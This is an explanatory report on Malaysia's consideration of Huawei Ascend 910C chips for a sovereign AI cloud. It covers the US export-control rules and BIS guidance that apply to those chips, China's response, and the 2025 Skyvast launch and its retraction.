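# Malaysia's evaluation of Huawei AI chips for its national AI project

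## Malaysia, Huawei and the competition over AI chips

Malaysia plans to spend 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) on a sovereign AI cloud, a government computing service for artificial intelligence. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the country was leaning toward chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, as the service's backbone. Deccan Chronicle also ran the story, under the title *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*. The sources said Malaysia was evaluating the Ascend 910C. US officials had warned in 2025 that using this chip could break American export rules. Nobody had signed a contract. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted a day later that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced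 a decision on a supplier.

If the purchase went ahead, it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The report drew attention more for this reason than for the money involved.

### What the chips do and how regulators measure them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel. The American company Nvidia leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei's rival line is Ascend.

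Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, an AI model learns patterns from very large datasets. In inference, the trained model answers users' prompts. Both stages are described in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of East and South-east Asia.

Developers link thousands of chips together to train large models. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train and one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that chip would need about 790 years. Ten thousand chips would need 29 days if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they take longer, because each chip has to keep exchanging partial results with the others and sits idle while it waits, so a slow network limits the whole cluster. A government that only wants to run finished models for its ministries needs far fewer chips than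 one that wants to train large models.

Memory also limits how fast a chip can run a model. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The hardware has to read nearly all of them to produce each new fragment of a word for a single user. If the memory delivers 3 terabytes a second, the user gets about 21 fragments a second, and faster arithmetic would not help. Designers reduce the problem by serving many users with each read and by stacking high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, but fast memory remains a bottleneck.

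Two chips with the same rated speed can do quite different amounts of useful work because of their software. Most developers write models in general-purpose frameworks, which rely on the chip maker's libraries to turn the model into efficient instructions for the hardware. Nvidia has been building its version, CUDA, since the 2000s, and much of the world's AI code depends on it. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to another maker has to adapt and retune that code, and will run into faults that few others have met.

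US export controls lean heavily on rated speed all the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces those controls, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

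The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers also scores 4,800, so a maker gains nothing under the rule by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

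Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data centre chip under export controls. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 could also be controlled if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough. The TPP formula does not include memory speed, networking or software. In the same document, however, BIS addressed clusters by asking industry for designs that would limit the traffic leaving a group of, for example, 256 accelerators, so that the group could train small or medium models but could not join a much larger machine. BIS was still using TPP in August 2026, when it required applicants for AI chip licences to state the total TPP of each item they wanted to export.

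### Huawei under US sanctions

In May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with goods under US export jurisdiction. BIS cited a US indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran, which the company denied. Officials were to review most applications to supply Huawei with a presumption of denial.

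The Entity List restricts sales to Huawei but not purchases from it, so the 2025 warning about Ascend chips needed a different legal basis.

Huawei suffered a greater setback in 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for the company. The rule applies export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Huawei designed advanced chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, partly with American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei has since depended mainly on Chinese factories, which lack the best foreign production tools.

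Huawei announced its Ascend line in October 2018, before the US sanctions, which later made it necessary for the company to keep developing its own accelerators. From October 2022 Washington also barred Nvidia's most advanced chips from China, leaving Huawei with many potential customers at home who could no longer buy the leading product. Huawei's accelerators still trailed Nvidia's by a wide margin in September 2026, according to Bloomberg, but its manufacturing outlook was improving and it was seeking data centre customers from South-east Asia to the Middle East.

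The United States competes by promoting sales of its AI technology as well as by restricting them. Through the American AI Exports Program, groups of US firms can offer foreign buyers a complete package of AI technology. Chosen groups may get government advocacy, priority in export licensing and access to federal financing. The U.S. Department of Commerce advertises the programme to companies interested in Malaysia in its *Malaysia Artificial Intelligence Opportunities*. The programme reflects Washington's worry that Chinese companies will gain the position in AI data centres that they won in telecommunications.

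### Malaysia's ties to both sides

Malaysia is the world's sixth-largest semiconductor exporter and does about 13% of global assembly, testing and packaging, according to the economy minister's figures in Xinhua's *E&E sector continues to drive Malaysia's exports, official says* (2026). In this late stage of production, factories cut finished wafers into chips, mount them and check that they work. Electrical and electronic goods made up 48.2% of the country's exports in the first five months of 2026, and semiconductors are about 65% of that category, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes nearly RM800 billion in electronics exports in 2026* (2026). Semiconductors are therefore nearly a third of Malaysia's exports, so a serious dispute with Washington over technology would put far more at risk than one computing project.

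Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and 117 projects have been approved, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The sovereign AI cloud would cost about 0.5% of that investment.

Much of the investment exists only as approvals. *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (Xinhua, 2026) cites government data showing 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) in approved data centre investment from 2021 to mid-2026. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), the trade minister told reporters in November 2026 that Malaysia's data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. AMRO estimated that actual capacity was no more than 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach 3,000 to 4,000 by 2029.

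Data centre developers came to Malaysia for its cheap electricity, plentiful water, low risk of earthquakes and proximity to Singapore, which has dense undersea cable connections and banned new large data centres from 2019 to 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the border from Singapore, went from almost no capacity in 2020 to around 80% of the national total in 2024. The benefits to the wider economy are small relative to the sums invested. AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value of construction spending stays in Malaysia, because operators import most of the equipment, and a typical centre employs 30 to 50 permanent staff. This helps explain why Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia does not want to be merely a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

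Malaysia is also attractive because it does business with both the United States and China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes the region as a place where American computing technology could meet Chinese demand. Projects by American firms account for much of the growth in Malaysia's AI data centres, and the country is an important market for Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese companies, cut off from direct imports of advanced chips since 2022, have reportedly leased computing power in South-east Asian data centres where those chips could legally run.

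Neither China nor the United States is clearly the bigger investor in Malaysia. Bernama's *Malaysia breaks investment record with RM426.7 billion in 2025* lists approved investments across all industries of 58.0 billion ringgit from China and 15.1 billion from the United States that year. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States led with about 60 billion, compared with 38 billion from China, according to Mustaffa.

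Huawei's place in Malaysia rests on telecommunications. Ilaria Carrozza and Giacomo Bruni, of the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, visited Kuala Lumpur in 2023 and found Huawei equipment popular even inside government agencies. But when Malaysia set up a state-owned company in 2021 to build a single national 5G network, the Swedish firm Ericsson won the tender with the cheapest and most attractive offer. The government later decided to allow a second network, and in 2023 US and European Union diplomats warned it that involving Huawei could endanger national security. Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil answered that Malaysia was a free market and that its phone companies could decide whether to work with Chinese suppliers.

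Carrozza and Bruni's explanation was mostly domestic. Officials and companies cared about coverage, reliability and cost, and nobody the two spoke to raised Chinese involvement as a national security problem. This evidence comes from conversations about 5G in 2023 and may not apply to a system meant to hold military and intelligence material. The commercial relationship has deepened since. In July 2026 Huawei signed a memorandum with Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency on cryptography, joint research and training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). On 8 September, the day after the Bloomberg report, Fahmi welcomed a Huawei plan to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026).

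### Three meanings of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to keep AI computing and data under its own legal and physical control. Few states are well placed to do this. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres. Only 132 had AI accelerators, and those regions were in 33 countries.

Governments use the phrase for at least three aims: to store data at home, to have a domestic organisation operate the machines, and to avoid depending on a particular foreign maker of the hardware. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, draws nearly the same lines. It asks how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which nationality of company owns the data centres, and which nationality of vendor supplies the accelerators. The answers can easily differ for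 one and the same building:

| Arrangement in Malaysia | Where the data is | Who operates the machines | Who made the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company using Nvidia chips | Malaysia | American company | American company |
| Telekom Malaysia using Nvidia chips | Malaysia | Malaysian company | American company |
| Telekom Malaysia using Ascend chips | Malaysia | Malaysian company | Chinese company |

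Bloomberg's sources said the government had selected Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecommunications company, as the operator. The company already had a partnership with Huawei and used Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure, but its existing AI computing service ran on Nvidia chips.

Anwar has criticised the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law under which American courts can order providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Selling a chip does not give Nvidia control of the customer's data, so a Malaysian operator outside US jurisdiction would meet most of his objection with chips from either supplier. The law is therefore a good reason to choose Telekom Malaysia over an American cloud company, but it gives Malaysia little reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia.

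The chip maker's nationality also matters because the maker controls software updates, spare parts and future supply, and its government may restrict any of these. A buyer also has to trust that the hardware contains no backdoors. US officials told Malaysian officials that they worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, including information from foreign governments. Malaysia cannot be sure that the US government will keep licensing American chips on terms Malaysia likes.

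Policy researchers mostly treat complete independence as unrealistic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that states may seek sovereignty in some parts of the technology and remain dependent in others. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments and found that they often leave buyers dependent in a different way. The think tank Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it move work between them.

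There is a case for Huawei on those terms, since a Chinese supplier would give Malaysia an alternative to American accelerators. But the gain depends on software that runs on both kinds of chip, and a government system built entirely on Ascend would still have a single foreign supplier.

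## The US warning of May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies around the world that buying or using advanced Chinese AI chips could break American export law. The warning is set out in its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which explains how BIS interprets existing rules and adds no new ban. BIS's argument is based on how Chinese companies make the chips, not where they sell them.

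### Which chips, which acts and which penalties

BIS named three Huawei accelerators, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples. The warning applies to any chip that reaches the performance thresholds of export control category 3A090 and comes from a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If Malaysia bought Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips instead, the warning would still apply as long as those chips also reach the thresholds.

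The 910C is well over the line. Published estimates of its speed range from about 375 to 400 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore:

- 2 × 375 × 16 = 12,000 at the low end
- 2 × 400 × 16 = 12,800 at the high end

Both figures are more than twice the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set.

Whether the warning covers a chip depends on its origin as well as its speed. The original Ascend 910 is not on the list because, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*, Huawei bought it legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020. BIS presumes that Chinese companies developed or produced the later models in violation of US export controls.

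Anyone who deals in those models without authorisation risks imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges, which would cut a company off from goods under US export jurisdiction. The BIS guidance gives no figures, but *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) puts the maximum for wilful violations at 20 years in prison and $1 million in criminal fines. Telekom Malaysia already has an Nvidia-based service, so losing access to American hardware could hurt it more than a fine.

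The prohibited acts cover nearly every stage of a purchase. The general prohibition does not mention negotiations, but BIS includes them in a related regulation on violations.

| Stage of a purchase by Telekom Malaysia | Acts the rules prohibit | Others who might be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with a supplier | Negotiating to facilitate a purchase | Resellers, consultants |
| Contract and payment | Ordering, buying, financing | Banks |
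| Delivery | Transporting, forwarding, storing | Freight and warehouse companies |
| Operation | Using, servicing | Maintenance contractors |
| Retirement | Removing, disposing of | Disposal companies |

As its one exception, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis of what an individual chip can do. This could matter to Malaysia while it is still evaluating the 910C. The exception would probably cover engineers who tested a few 910Cs on a bench, but probably not commercial talks with Huawei or a pilot system that ran real work for ministries.

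### From a Chinese factory to a Malaysian data centre

If Telekom Malaysia ordered a batch of Ascend 910C chips, the legal problem would arise in China before the order, when Huawei sends its design files to a factory and the factory sends back finished chips. This can happen even if both companies are Chinese and nothing crosses a border.

US rules can still apply to these dealings through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign chip can fall within US export jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as circuit design software. It can also do so if an essential piece of factory equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct product of such technology, even if the equipment was not made in America. BIS considers it likely that Chinese AI chips meet at least one of these conditions.

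The rule also has a destination condition, which a chip in category 3A090 meets if it is going to China or to a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is Chinese. A 910C meets this condition when the factory delivers it to Huawei. A separate version of the rule covers dealings with companies that carry certain footnotes on the Entity List, and Huawei has had one of these footnotes since 2020. Malaysia is not a restricted destination in this part of the rule, but that does not help Telekom Malaysia, because the chip is already under US jurisdiction when Huawei puts it on sale.

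Many transactions in goods under US jurisdiction need no licence, so a chip can fall under that jurisdiction and still be legal. But BIS sees a high probability that the companies needed licences to send the design files to the factory, to deliver the finished chips to Huawei, and to make any deal involving a company with one of the footnotes. Licence applications for Huawei face a presumption of denial, so the companies probably did not have these licences. If they didn't, somebody in China broke US rules in making the chip.

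General Prohibition 10, set out in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, also applies to buyers. It bars anyone from buying, financing, storing, using or servicing an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The principle resembles the law on handling stolen goods. Telekom Malaysia would have had no part in making the chips, but it would commit its own violation if it bought them knowing of an earlier one.

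BIS advises buyers to confirm with the supplier that both the transfer of the design to the factory and the delivery of the chip to the designer were authorised. Huawei is unlikely to be able to show this. Telekom Malaysia would then need permission from BIS, because no licence exceptions apply to General Prohibition 10. *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats this permission as a separate waiver and the prohibition as binding on people and companies outside the United States.

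Much of this argument is inference. BIS used the words "likely" and "may have", and it published no evidence about which machines or software were used to produce any particular Ascend chip.

### The phrase "anywhere in the world"

BIS worded the accompanying press release less carefully than the guidance. It originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times compared the two versions and found that BIS had replaced this with a milder sentence about alerting industry to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. BIS made the change within about three days, since Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* includes a note about it dated 16 May.

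The original sentence said that every user of the chips was breaking the law, which went further than BIS's legal argument. Using a 910C is a violation only if the chip is under US jurisdiction, somebody broke the rules in connection with it, and the user knows this. In the guidance, BIS presumes the first two conditions without proving them for any given chip, so its reasoning better supports a warning about risk.

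Little else changed for buyers. BIS kept the guidance in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The 910C is still on the list, and BIS still addresses the warning to people and companies "in the United States and abroad". The edit removed a claim of certainty but exempted no country. A Malaysian official who saw only the new press release could easily have thought Washington had backed down further than it had.

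### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded three times in a week. On 15 May its spokeswoman, He Yongqian, called the US move unilateral bullying (Zhong, 2025, *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed*). The two governments had agreed on a temporary trade truce in Geneva the weekend before. China still went ahead with its side of the truce, including lifting a ban on rare earth exports to the United States (Associated Press, 2025, *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend*, Broadband Breakfast).

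The ministry argued in a statement that the new wording left the guidance as discriminatory and as damaging to the market as before, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). It had also objected through bilateral channels, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was right on the main point, since the legal threat to buyers remained.

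On 21 May China went further, warning that any organisation or individual that carried out the US measures, or helped to, could be violating Chinese law, including the anti-foreign sanctions law, and would bear the legal consequences (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). According to Export Compliance Daily, that law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China.

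A Malaysian company could therefore face legal threats from both the US and China, but the Chinese threat is easier to avoid. China would have little to complain about if the company turned Huawei down because the chips were slow or expensive. The danger would come from citing the US guidance. Companies and officials therefore have a motive to keep quiet about the guidance even when it is the reason for their decision, so outsiders will find it hard to measure how many purchases it has stopped.

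### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the Ascend guidance in the same press release as its decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025. It would have introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first US export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

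The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could have kept importing chips with few limits, while countries under a US arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them. Malaysia was in the large middle group, where each country would have had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, not counting chips for specially approved data centre operators. The quota was a serious constraint for Malaysia, given its data centre plans.

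In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Lawyers expected negotiations with individual governments to replace the tiers. King & Wood Mallesons' *Trump administration’s AI export shake-up* (2025) gave the United Arab Emirates as an early example and warned that South-east Asian countries that had served as channels to China would need to be careful.

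Presenting the two decisions together was politically useful, because dropping the rule on its own would have looked like a retreat on export controls. The title of the press release paired the decision to drop the rule with a promise to strengthen controls on chips, and BIS issued three pieces of guidance to support that promise. The first warned about using Ascend chips, the second cautioned the public about letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models, and the third advised American companies on how to prevent goods from being diverted.

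The package also had a commercial logic, because a country that hit its quota of American chips would have a reason to buy from Huawei. Removing the quotas made American chips easier to get, so countries had less reason to turn to Chinese chips, which the guidance also made riskier to own. BIS did not explain the package in quite this way, but it did say that the purpose was to maintain America's global dominance in AI. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Peter Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, similarly argued that BIS wanted to deter American and foreign companies from using advanced Chinese chips in place of American designs.

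The Diffusion Rule remained unrepealed for the next 18 months, although BIS had told its officers not to enforce it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that the decision probably had little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but it added to the confusion among exporters.

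Some of that confusion concerned Chinese companies in countries like Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. That requirement dated from November 2023 and stayed in force after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally repealed the rule, which it had never enforced, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in November 2026.

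### What counts as knowledge

General Prohibition 10 applies only to people who know about a violation, but the guidance makes it difficult for a buyer to plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum explains that knowledge, in US export law, includes awareness of a high probability that a violation exists or will occur. BIS used the same phrase, "high probability", when it described the missing licences. By publishing its view, it tried to make sure that every buyer would meet the definition.

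BIS had used this technique once before. Until 2022, General Prohibition 10 mostly came up when companies reported their own violations and needed permission to keep handling the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of US controls. Anyone who then refuelled or repaired one of those planes could not claim ignorance.

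The chip guidance applies the technique more broadly. BIS could identify individual aircraft and flights they had made, but it asks buyers to presume a violation for a whole class of chips, based on what it believes about Chinese factories. A buyer could in principle rebut the presumption by showing that BIS had authorised the production. It could also argue that BIS was wrong about the technology, though Huawei and its manufacturers would hold the evidence. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have the harder job of proving a wilful violation.

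Law firms have generally advised clients to take the warning seriously. Freshfields describes the guidance as notice of a risk, and says the risk extends to people who merely have reason to know of a violation. Malaysia would have an especially weak claim to ignorance because the warning covers the exact chips it was considering (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

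### How far the prohibition reaches

Lawyers disagree mainly about activities that involve the chip only indirectly. After publishing the guidance, BIS officials told industry groups that they would see a problem in most activities with some connection to an advanced Chinese chip. One example was supplying a component to a third party that builds it into a server containing such a chip. Another was providing a software update for a computer that uses one. If the software supports the chip's operation, officials would treat the update as servicing the chip.

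Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this position unclear. The prohibition covers dealings in the item involved in a violation. A company that sells an ordinary component for the same server is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum urged BIS to set out its interpretation and legal reasoning in an official document so that companies would not have to rely on remarks at meetings.

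I would be a mistake to treat this as a technicality.

An AI cloud also needs network switches, storage, ordinary processors and a lot of software, and American companies sell many of these products. If they accept the broad reading, they may refuse to supply or support a system built on Ascend. That could make the project harder even if BIS takes no action against Malaysia.

It is also unclear whether a cloud customer "uses" the chips. In its guidance, BIS did not address the case of a ministry that sends questions to a model on Telekom Malaysia's servers but does not operate the hardware.

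### Enforcement and leverage

As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a US penalty against anyone for buying or using Ascend chips. This may be because Huawei has few known customers for them abroad. But it has many in China, and the guidance as worded covers them too, so BIS has evidently not tried to enforce the prohibition against everyone it applies to.

The US government has been more active against companies that sell to Huawei. In June 2026 the German technology company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million to settle allegations that it had improperly exported products to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Bosch cooperated and avoided criminal prosecution. The sales, made between 2020 and 2024, were worth $72 million, according to Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’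 sales*. The case is evidence that US authorities can make a large foreign company pay, but it concerned controlled goods going to Huawei. A case against a buyer of Huawei's chips would depend on the much less tested argument about how those chips were developed and produced. Penalties for export violations are rising, and bills before Congress could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

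A foreign government is harder for the United States to punish than a company, since it cannot realistically fine or imprison a Malaysian ministry. Telekom Malaysia has less protection. In a 2023 case about the Turkish state-owned bank Halkbank, the US Supreme Court held that the main US statute on foreign state immunity does not cover criminal prosecutions. Even so, prosecuting a state-linked company from a friendly country over a government computing project would be a drastic step.

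The US government has easier ways to apply pressure. It could put Telekom Malaysia on the Entity List, or raise the purchase in trade talks with Malaysia, which depends heavily on semiconductor exports. In 2026, US officials also objected to Huawei equipment on security grounds, and those objections do not depend on General Prohibition 10.

The United States can put pressure on Malaysia most directly through the supply of American chips. This pressure was fairly weak in May 2025, because BIS had just stopped enforcing the rule that would have required licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia. It became much stronger on 19 November 2026, when a new licence requirement took effect for Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the requirement, which excludes qualifying American-owned customers.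 BIS did not link it to purchases of Ascend chips, but if Telekom Malaysia wants more Nvidia hardware, BIS can now delay or refuse the licence without having to prove anything about how Huawei made the 910C.

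## Malaysia announces and disowns a Huawei AI system, May 2025

Six days after BIS published its warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to run Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. A day later, the trade ministry said the project did not belong to the government.

The plan had been public since 10 April 2025, when the Ministry of Digital announced six memoranda of understanding between Malaysian and Chinese organisations (Government of Malaysia, *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies*, 2025). In one of them, Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary and a local company called Skyvast Cloud agreed to create a "sovereign AI cloud" using Huawei's Ascend chips, servers, cloud software and networking. Skyvast would look for customers in Malaysia and elsewhere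 in South-east Asia. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, attended the exchange of documents. The next day, Huawei Malaysia promoted the project as the first deployment of Ascend chips outside China, according to Malaysia SME.

### Monday 19 May: the launch

Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching launched the "Strategic AI Infrastructure" on 19 May. Skyvast led the project, and its partners were Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese company that checks chips. The partners were starting with a single server, the AlterMatic DT250, which had eight accelerators and ran a language model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to Bernama's *Malaysia Launches Region’s First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025), the server had 20% higher performance and 30% lower energy use than "industry peers". The article did not name the peers, so the figures mean little.

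Skyvast and Leadyo planned to have 3,000 accelerators running by 2026. Customers would rent computing time on them or pay for finished AI tools. Bernama named five early users, including the Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Communications and a public university. On the same day, the publicly traded distributor VSTECS (2025) announced that it would sell Skyvast's services to companies and public institutions across Malaysia.

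Teo presented the launch as a matter of national independence. She called it "a national declaration" and warned that Malaysia could otherwise end up on infrastructure governed by others, "under laws written by others". At the press conference she said that the data would stay in Malaysia and that Malaysians would manage and use it. But she also launched a "Trusted Data Zone" linking the Malaysian technology town of Cyberjaya with a free trade zone in Shanghai, to support cross-border AI development. It is unclear what data, if any, Skyvast's customers would have sent through it.

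Domino Theory questioned whether the project offered more sovereignty than its American competitors. Nvidia was already working with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL on a $4.3 billion computing project, which also supplied foreign hardware to a local company. By the standards in the sovereign AI table above, the two projects differ only in the nationality of the chip maker.

### Tuesday 20 May: Sacks's post and the retraction

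David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X: "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." He used "stack" to mean the combination of chips, servers and AI model. He added that the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". Fortune (2025) described the post as a defence of that decision.

The launch only modestly supported his argument, since the rule's quotas had never applied. But Huawei and Skyvast signed their memorandum five weeks before the quotas were due to take effect, and the prospect of quotas may have made a Chinese supplier more attractive.

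Bloomberg then asked Teo's office for comment. The office replied that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei and gave no explanation. It did not withdraw the rest of the speech, and nobody announced that the project was cancelled.

### Wednesday 21 May: the trade ministry's statement

The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which deals with trade permits and US export authorities, went further than Teo's office. In *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025), it said the initiative was "privately driven", had not been "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" by the government, and was not part of any intergovernmental agreement or national technology programme.

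MITI also promised full compliance with export control laws and with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". It did not mention the United States, but the phrase very likely referred to the BIS guidance issued eight days earlier. The ministry qualified its promise by favouring rules based on the multilateral principles of the World Trade Organisation, a description that arguably does not fit a unilateral US control, and by reaffirming Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policy. The statement gave Washington some reassurance without accepting that the US rules bound Malaysia.

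By then, a Huawei representative had also told Bloomberg that the company had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

The evidence for these statements is uneven:

| Date in 2025 | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Huawei and Skyvast will create an AI cloud with Ascend chips | Ministry of Digital press release |
| 19 May | Malaysia will deploy 3,000 Huawei units by 2026 | Teo's prepared remarks, which Bloomberg reviewed, and local coverage |
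| 20 May | The full Chinese stack has arrived | Sacks's post on X, which Bloomberg and others quoted |
| 20 May | Teo's office retracts her remarks on Huawei | A reply to Bloomberg |
| By 21 May | Huawei has sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia | A Huawei representative's comment to Bloomberg |
| 21 May | The government did not develop, endorse or coordinate the project | MITI's published statement |

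The retraction and Huawei's denial both come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Taipei Times carried and Malaysian outlets repeated. Neither Teo's office nor Huawei appears to have published its own statement.

Some of the launch coverage is also missing references to Huawei's chips. A syndicated copy of The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025) has a sentence about Ascend servers and the 3,000 chips. The version on The Vibes' own site lacked that sentence in October 2026 but was otherwise nearly identical. In Bernama's report, timestamped 4:21 p.m. on 20 May, the day of the retraction, Teo hails the first deployment of "chips and servers" outside China, with a gap just before "chips" where a name would fit. Somebody probably removed the references from both articles, but neither outlet has explained the gaps.

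### Was it a national programme?

MITI was right about ownership. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reported that Skyvast was a private company with no government shareholding. Nobody has produced a government contract or budget line for the project. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* put the cost at $100 million for the cloud and data zone and $60 million for accelerators, and mentioned no public money.

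The claim that the government had not endorsed the project is much harder to accept. A deputy minister launched it, called it a "strategic national asset" and linked it to her ministry's core mandate. Another ministry had publicised the agreement behind it, and the Prime Minister's Office was on the list of users. Skyvast also had official support for other work. A Perlis state body was its group's partner in a planned technology park, according to MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis set to drive digital economy growth* (2025), and Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil attended a signing ceremony for the park. MITI may have meant that the cabinet had never formally approved the AI project, which could well be true, but the government had endorsed it in the ordinary sense of the word.

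### Had any chips arrived?

The 3,000 units were only planned, and news outlets disagreed on what they were. The Vibes called them chips, Bernama called them GPUs, and Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* called them servers. At eight chips per server, 3,000 servers would hold 24,000 chips.

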